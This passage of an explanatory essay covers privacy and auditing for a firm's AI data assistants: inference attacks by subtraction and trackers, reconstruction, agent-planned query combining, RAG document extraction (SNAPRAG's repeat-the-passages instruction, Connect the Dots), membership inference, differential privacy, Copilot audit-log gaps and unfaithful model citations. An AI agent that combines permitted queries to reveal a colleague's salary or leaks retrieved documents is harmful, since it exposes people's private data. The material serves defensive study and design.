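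Confidentiality labels are a weaker substitute for tight permissions. John reports that in February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a coding error that let Copilot Chat summarise e-mails labelled confidential, despite a policy meant to block this. The e-mails were in users' own sent and draft folders, so the harm was probably small. A similar error could do much more damage in a firm that relies on labels to make up for loose permissions.

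### Working out a salary by subtraction

Correcting the ACLs doesn't stop people from combining answers. Suppose the firm lets managers ask for the total pay of any group of employees, but not for individual salaries outside their own teams. Finance has ten people, one of whom joined in March. Ben asks for the total pay in finance, and then for the total among people in finance who joined before March:

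```
total with the new hire      612,000
total without the new hire   547,000
difference                    65,000
```

The new hire earns 65,000. Ben is permitted to ask both questions, so a check that considers each one separately would allow both. If he kept a payroll report from February, he needs to ask only the first question.

If the firm refused to give totals for fewer than five people, it would still give them for Ben's groups, which have ten and nine. Raising the minimum rarely solves the problem, as Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed in *The Tracker*. They studied databases that give only statistics, such as counts and totals, and refuse any group of fewer than k people. If the database holds n people, it must also refuse groups of more than n − k. Otherwise an attacker could subtract the total for everyone except the victim from the total for everyone.

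An attacker can get around both limits with a tracker, a group that is large enough to query and that helps isolate a smaller one. In an example with 12 people at a university and a minimum group size of two, Dodd is the only female computer science professor. The database won't give a total for her alone, but it gives the total salary of all five women (90,000) and of the four who aren't computer science professors (75,000). The difference, 15,000, is Dodd's salary.

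This method needs a new tracker for each victim, while a general tracker works for the whole database. It can be any group T with at least 2k and at most n − 2k members. If C is the small group the attacker wants to know about, the calculation is:

```
everyone = total(T) + total(not T)
total(C) = total(T or C) + total(not T or C) − everyone
```

Together, the two totals on the second line count the members of C twice and everybody else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. Using the men as T gives 119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000, which is again Dodd's 15,000.

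In a firm of 1,000 people with a minimum group size of 50, any group of 100 to 900 people would work as a general tracker, such as everyone hired before a certain year. General trackers can exist until the minimum reaches 250, a quarter of the firm. At that minimum, managers could no longer get statistics on most departments. Even without a general tracker, the database may not be secure.

The attack works only if the data stays the same throughout and the attacker can combine conditions freely, as a text-to-SQL assistant allows. The firm could record each manager's questions and refuse any question that would complete a subtraction, but two managers could get around this by asking one question each and comparing the answers.

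### Reconstruction from approximate answers

The firm could also make the totals less exact. If it rounds them to the nearest 10,000, Ben sees 610,000 and 550,000 and estimates the salary at 60,000. He can improve the estimate by asking about other groups that include the new hire.

In 2003 Dinur and Nissim proved that small errors in the answers can't protect a database that answers many questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof with a database in which each person has one yes-or-no secret. In the firm, the secret might be whether someone earns more than 60,000. The attacker already knows everything else about the staff, and asks how many people in a chosen group have a "yes". Each answer may be wrong by up to E people.

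If a database's counts are off by at most E, an attacker who asks about every possible group can recover the yes-or-no secrets of all but at most 4E people. The attacker writes down any list of guesses whose counts are all within E of the database's answers. If the list were wrong about more than 4E people, it would make the same kind of mistake, such as a false "no", about more than 2E of them. The attacker has already asked about the group made up of exactly those people. For that group, the true count and the list's count would differ by more than 2E, which is impossible because both are within E of the database's answer. With 1,000 employees and errors of up to 50, at most 200 guesses can be wrong.

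Nobody could carry out this attack on 1,000 people, because they form 2^1,000 possible groups. Dinur and Nissim's second attack is practical because it uses randomly chosen groups, and the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of people. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds guesses that fit the answers. The attack makes at most a constant times E² wrong guesses, so it works well if E is far below the square root of the number of people, which is about 32 for this firm.

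Larger errors don't guarantee privacy either. Cohen and colleagues describe a system that answers from a random half of the records. Nobody can reconstruct the whole database from its answers, but those answers may reveal everything about the people in that half.

These attacks also work in practice. Some of the same researchers reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent this. The US Census Bureau adopted a stronger method, differential privacy, for the 2020 census because of a larger demonstration it ran in 2018.

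### Data agents that combine answers

An AI agent can do the subtraction for the user. In their June 2026 study of six data-analysis systems, Wang and colleagues tested 14 kinds of attack, including two that combine permitted queries to reveal protected data. In one, the user chooses the queries step by step, and in the other, the user sets a single broad task and the agent plans the queries. For each kind of attack, the researchers wrote five templates and adapted each to five databases, making 25 attempts per system. They also repeated all the attacks with other models, for a total of 3,075 tests.

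| System | User plans the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 0% | 4% |
| Google BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Four open-source agents | 8% to 44% | 20% to 40% |

With 25 attempts, 4% is one success and 12% is three. Even the result of zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence.

The choice of model made a large difference. When one open-source agent, DB-GPT, planned the queries itself, it succeeded in 40% of tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 and in 4% to 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. When the user planned the queries, the success rate was 44% with DeepSeek and 16% to 32% with the others. Newer models may do better still.

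The low rates for some systems are only partly reassuring, because they measure how often an agent produced the disclosure, not whether the permissions allowed it. If the database will answer both of Ben's questions, he can always do the subtraction himself. Some of the successes may instead be due to shared accounts with excessive permissions. Wang and colleagues link both attacks to these accounts as well as to the lack of any limit on combined answers, and they don't report separate results for each cause.

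Wang and colleagues overstate the difference when they call the risk of permitted answers revealing a secret distinctive to data agents, since Denning and colleagues described the same problem 47 years earlier. But with an agent, the user doesn't need to know how to work out the secret, or even want it. Suppose Ben asks why finance's pay bill rose in March. A capable agent might compare the totals, see that one person joined, and report that the new hire earns 65,000. A human analyst might notice that this would reveal a salary and mention only that somebody had joined. The agent might do the same, but the firm can't rely on it. Wang and colleagues didn't compare agents with human analysts.

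They recommend tracking what the agent has disclosed over a whole session instead of checking each query separately. This could catch Ben if he asks both questions in one conversation. If he asks the second question the next day, or another manager asks it, the firm would have to track disclosures across sessions and users to catch the problem.

### Extracting documents by asking about them

Sometimes a firm wants people to benefit from documents they aren't allowed to read. Suppose Cleo and other contractors can ask an assistant for technical advice based on 1,000 notes about past support cases. The notes contain customers' details, so the developer tells the model to give advice without quoting the notes.

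Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), in *SNAPRAG*, automated an attack on this kind of system:

1. The attacker sends a question with an added instruction to repeat the retrieved passages.
2. A program saves any passages it has not seen before.
3. The program changes words in a saved passage until its embedding is far from the texts already used, while keeping it close to the subject of the collection.
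4. The attacker sends the altered text as the next question, with the same instruction, and repeats the process.

The attack needs neither knowledge of the target's models nor a language model to write the questions. It recovered up to 96.9% of a collection within a fixed number of questions. Moderating both the questions and the answers reduced the leak, but the attack still recovered between 50.7% and 96.3% of the collection on four of five targets.

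An attacker can also avoid suspicious instructions by asking only ordinary questions. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that asks such questions and builds a graph of the things mentioned in the answers. If the graph contains a fault but no repair for it, for example, the program asks how to repair it. After 1,000 questions to systems with 1,000 documents each, the attack covered 66.8% of the documents on average, and 84.4% in the best case. GPT-4o-mini completely blocked an older attack that openly asked for the text, but the ordinary questions still covered 46.5% to 79.9% of the documents. Having a model rewrite each question before the search, partly to remove harmful instructions, raised average coverage on another system from 69% to 74%.

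Coverage overstates how much text the attacker gets. Yao and colleagues counted a document as covered once the search had retrieved it, even if the answer revealed little of it. The search retrieved ten documents per question, so 1,000 questions gave 10,000 chances to reach 1,000 documents. In a more demanding test, they built substitute assistants from the collected answers alone. These could answer only 38% to 53% of the test questions, but even that is a serious loss for a firm that sells access to its knowledge.

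Limiting the number of questions slows such attacks. At 20 questions a day, Cleo would need 50 days to ask 1,000, but ten contractors working together would need only five days. Few researchers have studied defences against this kind of gradual loss. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack studies examine effects across many questions or records, while only 2 of 56 defence studies examine how to protect against them. The firm's safest option is to remove customers' details before it indexes the notes.

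### Confirming that a document exists

Sometimes the existence of a document is secret. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) gives the examples of a patient's record, a contract and an internal compliance document. A membership inference attack tests whether a collection contains a particular text. The attacker starts with a copy of the text, or a good guess at it, and asks questions that the system could answer correctly only if it had the document. If Cleo suspects that the firm has a note about a data breach at a certain customer, a few precise answers about the breach may confirm that the note exists.

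The attack in that study needs only about five questions, so a limit of 20 a day would not prevent it. The attacker may not even need an exact copy of the text. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) found that its attacks often outperformed earlier ones when the attacker had only a paraphrase. A defence that combines the results of several prompts substantially reduced the leak from one of its two attacks.

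### Differential privacy

Differential privacy can limit a single record's influence on answers as well as on trained models, which protects against both reconstruction and membership inference. Let M be the system, D the database, D′ the same database with one record added or removed, and S any set of possible answers. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, gives the standard definition, which must hold for every such D, D′ and S:

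```
Pr[M(D) in S]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ
```

A smaller privacy parameter ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The term δ (delta) allows a small exception and is often zero. If both are zero, the definition amounts to noninterference for every record at once, so no answer can depend on the data and the system is useless. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including a record can make an answer at most about 2.7 times as likely.

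For a total, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution. The scale of the noise is the most that one person can change the total, divided by ε. Suppose the firm counts any salary above 200,000 as 200,000 and sets ε to 1:

```
noise scale = 200,000 / 1 = 200,000
```

This scale is also the average size of the error. The damage it does depends on the size of the group:

| Group | True total | Average error in the total | Average error in the mean salary |
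|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 520,000 | 200,000 (38%) | 20,000 |
| 1,000 people | 61,000,000 | 200,000 (0.3%) | 200 |

The noise makes the figure for ten people useless but hardly affects the figure for the whole firm. Ben also learns very little about a salary of 65,000 by subtracting one noisy total from another, because the difference is wrong by 300,000 on average. Unlike a minimum group size, this protection works no matter what else he knows.

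Each answer uses part of a privacy budget, because the values of ε add up. With a hundred answers at ε = 1, the total guarantee is only ε = 100, which is practically no protection. To keep the total at 1, the firm would have to set ε to 0.01 for each answer, which would raise the noise scale to 20 million, about a third of its payroll. If the managers might share their answers, a single budget must cover all of them.

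Repeating a question is one way to exploit a system that ignores this budget. If the system adds fresh noise each time, Ben can ask 100 times and average the answers, which makes the typical error about ten times smaller. The software could save the first noisy answer and reuse it, but people can phrase the same SQL query in many ways, so it may not recognize a repeat. A simpler solution is to calculate a fixed table of noisy statistics once a year and let the assistant read only that. Staff can then ask about the table as often as they like, because reusing a protected result consumes no more of the budget.

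### Differential privacy for written answers

Systems that write text can't add numerical noise to a sentence, so they have to randomise something else. In one design described by Zhang, software divides the retrieved documents into groups, and the model proposes the next word from each group separately. A noisy vote then chooses the word, so a single document has little influence. One such system mostly needed ε of at least 10 per answer to do better than a model with no documents. At ε = 10, a document could make an answer about 22,000 times as likely. Over 100 answers, the guarantee weakens to ε = 1,000, and Zhang found that more precise general accounting barely improves it.

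*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that selects a few common keywords with differential privacy and gives the model only those. According to Zhang, the method is useful from an ε of about 2 per answer. It suits questions that a few keywords can answer. The paper acknowledges that differential privacy can make retrieved material less useful and increase the risk that the model invents facts.

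Another approach gives each document its own privacy budget. *Private-RAG* (2025) uses a filter that tracks privacy loss and stops before the total exceeds the limit. *ScoreShield* (2026) cites a system of this type that answered 100 questions with a total ε of 10. However, documents drop out as they use up their budgets. In the results Zhang lists for one such system, each document had enough budget for only one use. The support note that contractors need most often would therefore be among the first to drop out.

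The firm could also use the whole budget once, to create an artificial collection that imitates the real one. The assistant can then answer any number of questions from this collection, as long as it never consults the originals. It could probably tell Cleo which faults customers report most often, but it couldn't tell Ben when Dana last got a raise. No strongly private system could answer Ben's question reliably, because the answer depends on a single record, so the firm has to rely on permissions for questions like his.

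The privacy guarantee may also cover less than it seems to, because the systems Zhang reviews protect individual documents and a customer may appear in many. If a customer appears in 20 notes and ε is 10 for each note, the general guarantee for that customer is ε = 200, which is much weaker.

Showing sources removes the protection for any document shown. The assistant can't display a note that isn't in the collection, so differential privacy requires that the chance of displaying the note when it is in the collection be at most δ, whatever the value of ε. The firm therefore can't promise contractors differential privacy for its notes and also show them the original passages so they can check the answers.

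## What the audit log can still show

Suppose Dana in finance complains that Ben knows about her last raise. An auditor investigating the complaint would want to know who asked, what the system read, what it disclosed, and to whom. The auditor can't learn any of this from the noninterference proof.

When Ben queries the database directly, the log answers the first two questions with his user name and his statement. pgAudit doesn't save the returned values, but the auditor can reconstruct them by restoring the database to that moment from a backup and running the same statement as Ben. The other two answers follow, because he received exactly what the query returned. An assistant can break each of these links:

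| How Ben got his answer | Who asked? | What did the system read? | What did it disclose? | To whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the database | Ben | One Dana's row | The same row | Ben |
| Shared service account | Lost | Both Danas' rows | Lost | Lost |
| Separate vector index | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Cached answer | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Query run as Ben, paraphrased by a model | Ben | One Dana's row | Lost | Ben, if the assistant told nobody else |

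Under a service account, the log records the user as `assistant`, no matter who was using it. With a separate index, the latest entry may be from the indexing program, which read all 1,000 rows the night before. A cached answer is worse because the log shows Ana's original query and nothing for Ben, so an auditor would identify the wrong person. A paraphrase hides less. If Ben asks whether Dana is due a raise and the model replies "probably not before spring", the auditor can see that the model received the date but not how much of it Ben learned.

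Other components can fill these gaps in the database's log, but those components have to be built. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that the standard retrieval design has no mechanism for recording which versions of which documents went into an answer.

A gap in the log matters most when the firm wants to prove that something didn't happen. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a claim is auditable only if someone specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding the claim. "In March the assistant gave Ben no record from outside his team" could meet this standard, whereas "Our assistant is secure" does not. If a required record is missing, the right verdict is "undecidable".

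### Missing entries in Microsoft's logs

In 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot could return a file's contents with no matching entry in the audit log. Pistachio, a security-training company, reported the flaw on 4 July and gives its own account in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. Microsoft completed its fix on 17 August. It may have had much longer to act, since heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury of Zenity described the problem at a security conference in August 2024.

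Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". It didn't assign a CVE number, the public identifier for a software vulnerability, because customers would receive the fix automatically. On 14 August it told Pistachio that it had no plans to disclose the flaw. Pistachio objects to that decision, though it accepts that Microsoft's rules don't require a CVE number at that rating. Entries could go missing by accident, so any customer's log might be incomplete, and some customers need those logs for legal compliance.

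Pistachio has the better argument, because a firm investigating a leak from July 2025 still needs to know that a missing log entry doesn't prove a file wasn't accessed. The fix does work for new entries. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test in which the log listed the files correctly.

So in the firm's own assistant, the component that releases the data should write the log entry. The search service should log the identifiers of the chunks before it passes them to the model, and return nothing if it can't write to the log. The component that sends the answer to Ben's screen should log the answer in the same way. Neither entry then depends on the model's behaviour, though a broken log will stop the assistant from working.

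Investigators also have to search for "CopilotInteraction" events, which Microsoft records instead of the usual "FileAccessed" events when Copilot reads a file for someone. Pistachio considers this logging correct, since the person didn't open the file.

Changes to an assistant's settings need logging too. In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, Knowles (2026) reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants didn't log changes to an assistant's login requirement, its conversation logging, the list of people it was shared with, or its published version. Someone with editing rights could have opened an assistant to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log, leaving no record of either change. Knowles presents this attack as hypothetical.

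Knowles's employer, the monitoring company Datadog, reported the gaps on 2 September. Microsoft rated them "important" and fixed all four by 5 October, but in November Datadog found that two of the events were again not appearing reliably in the log. Microsoft worked on another fix, then said on 2 March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. The two companies still disagreed when Knowles published her account eight days later.

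Datadog found the gaps by making each change itself, waiting 24 hours and searching the log. The firm can run the same test on its own assistant. It should repeat the test regularly, because a single test in October would have missed the later failure.

### Retrieved, cited and influential records

Suppose the search places ten chunks in the context, the model cites two of them, and four affect the answer. An auditor who asks what Ben's request gave the model access to needs to see all ten chunks. Any of them could have affected the answer, and ordinary code can list them exactly.

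A citation is part of the model's output, so it can be wrong in the same ways as the rest of the answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI systems while they run, notes that for the four vendors it examined, the model generates the citations, with no tamper-evident link to the source. An attacker can also try to suppress a citation, as in EchoLeak.

Even without an attacker, models sometimes write an answer first and then look for a passage to attach to it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) called this post-rationalisation and introduced a test for it, which Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated with better controls:

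1. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the model didn't cite for it.
3. They ask again and see whether the citation moves to the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still there. With an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model, added words changed the citation for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three models trained further to find correct answers did no better overall. The test measures how easily planted words can attract a citation, so the share of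 wrong citations in normal use may differ.

The answer may not come from the retrieved passages at all. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages. If the model still gave the original date, it must have relied on what it had learned in training. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation. How often a model gave the original date also depended on how far off the false date was. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was a few years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

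The usual check, in which a second model judges whether a passage supports the claim, did no better than chance at finding these cases. The checkers may have been bad at noticing a changed number. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the result to models choosing citations that agree with their answers, but that explanation doesn't fit their test very well, because the altered passages contradicted the answers.

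Abbas and colleagues also compared ten methods of telling the two kinds of claim apart. The best method ranked a claim from memory above a claim from the passages about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ContextCite, a well-known method that removes parts of the context at random and measures the effect, scored 50.7% on the one model they tested it with. Even with their own detector, which was one of the two best, fewer than half of the flagged claims came from memory. All the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The problem should be rarer for personnel records than for general knowledge, since Dana's raise was not in a public model's training data.

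A more direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it and ask the question again. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, did this for each of the ten documents retrieved for one question. One of the cited documents had little influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. The threshold was designed to label about half of the documents influential, which makes the count of seven less notable. Because the method needs 11 runs of the model per question, Faizan and Alharthi left it out of their main evaluation of 7,405 questions. It can also miss influence when two documents contain the same fact, since removing only one of them changes nothing.

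Tracing works much better for planted text. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights, numbers inside the model that reflect how strongly it draws on each earlier token as it writes. It averages the highest weights in each passage and repeats this on random subsets of the context, so that similar passages don't hide one another. On one set of questions with planted instructions, it achieved 95% precision and 95% recall in about ten seconds per case. An earlier method, TracLLM, reached 80% on both and took more than 100 seconds. Planted text is probably easier to trace because its author wrote it to control the answer.

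If Ana's ticket summary contains something odd, the firm could use this method to trace it to Cleo's ticket. If the summary came from a commercial model whose weights the firm can't inspect, it would need to use an open model instead for the tracing. It would also need the original context, so tracing can't replace a record of what the search retrieved.

### A sufficient log entry

For Ben's question, answered by text-to-SQL under his own permissions, the log entry could look like this:

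| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | No. 4471, 4 December 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Person | `ben`, from his login token, using `assistant` |
| Question | "When did Dana last get a raise?" |
| Generated query | `SELECT last_raise FROM staff WHERE name = 'Dana';` |
| Records and versions | `staff`, row 417, version 12 |
| Policy version | `who_reads`, version 3 |
| Model version | Model name and version, settings, prompt template 8 |
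| Answer | "Dana last got a raise in March." |
| Recipients | `ben`, on screen |

The model writes the query and the answer, but ordinary code copies both into the log and fills in everything else.

Filling in the record field takes some extra work because Ben's query returns a date without a row number, so the application has to fetch the number as well. PostgreSQL doesn't give each row a lasting version number, so the firm has to add one or keep a history of changes. If Ben asks for his team's average salary, the entry should list all ten rows used to calculate it. When the Dana in finance complains, the auditor can then search for her row number and find every request that used her record.

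The policy version shows whether Ben was allowed to see the record at the time, even if the rule has changed since. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of open AI agents, includes the same field in its sample log entry, along with labels showing where each input came from and where the output went.

When an answer comes from documents, the record field needs more detail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the chunks, their source documents, their similarity scores, the access filter and the version of the embedding model, which is needed because scores from different versions can't be compared. If the answer comes from a cache, the entry should include the record identifiers from the original request and name Ben as the new recipient.

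According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit records identify the user, each file or message Copilot accessed, its sensitivity label, any policy that blocked access, and the name and version of the model. They hold only message identifiers for the question and answer, so an auditor needs the stored conversation to find out what Copilot disclosed. Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, explains that investigators using Microsoft's compliance tool may see the user, the time and the files but no prompt, either because the tool never captured the text or because the investigators lack a separate permission to read it.

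The recipient field covers only what the assistant does. If Ben copies the answer into an e-mail, the assistant cannot record it. The auditor also cannot tell from a single entry that Ben has worked out a salary by combining several permitted answers, but can look for that across entries.

### The log as a sensitive store

A log that stores full questions and answers is another copy of the personnel data. A year of Ana's conversations could contain most of the salaries. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is a high-value target for this reason. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, reports that a leak in October 2026 exposed private AI chats and business documents.

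Audit records can also create a legal risk. Office 365 IT Pros relays a law firm's warning that if records show Copilot consulted certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand them, even if Copilot read them only briefly while searching.

The firm can reduce the risk by splitting the log in two. One part holds names, times and record identifiers, which are enough for most investigations. The other holds the encrypted text of questions and answers, which investigators need separate approval to read. The first part is still sensitive, since a list of people whose records HR looked up before a round of dismissals would suggest who was being considered.

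Another option is to store only a hash of the text, a short fingerprint calculated from it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that does this by default for every prompt and response. If Ben produces a copy of the answer he got, the auditor can check it against the hash, but if nobody kept the text, the hash can't show what he was told. Plain hashes also give short answers little protection. Someone who guesses that the answer was "Dana last got a raise in" followed by a month only has to try twelve months. Calculating the hash with a secret key prevents this, provided the key isn't stored with the log.

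The log also has to resist tampering, especially by the assistant itself. A common method is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that nobody can change or delete an old entry unnoticed. This chain makes it harder to erase Dana's data when she asks. If the firm computes the hashes from the encrypted text, it can destroy the key for her entries, as with her embedding, without breaking the chain.

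### Replaying an answer

Running a language model again on saved inputs often fails to reproduce its original answer, even when the model is set to choose the most likely token every time. The firm therefore can't rely on rerunning the model for an auditor instead of storing its answers, as it could with a database query.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending a large open model the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times, so a second run would have matched the first less than 8% of the time. The texts differed because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are. A different batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which changes the rounding and occasionally the next token.

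All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, so Ben's one-sentence answer might well replay correctly, but a long summary for Ana probably wouldn't.

A firm that runs its own model can make the results repeatable by fixing the order of the calculations. With this change, all 1,000 texts were the same. In a separate speed test, the change raised the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with a similar method. A firm that uses an outside provider depends on the provider to offer repeatable results and keep the old version of the model available.

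*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which reruns agents to find out why they failed, records the model's original output and reports how often the replay matches it. The firm should likewise save the original answer when it sends it to Ben, because a rerun may produce a different one.
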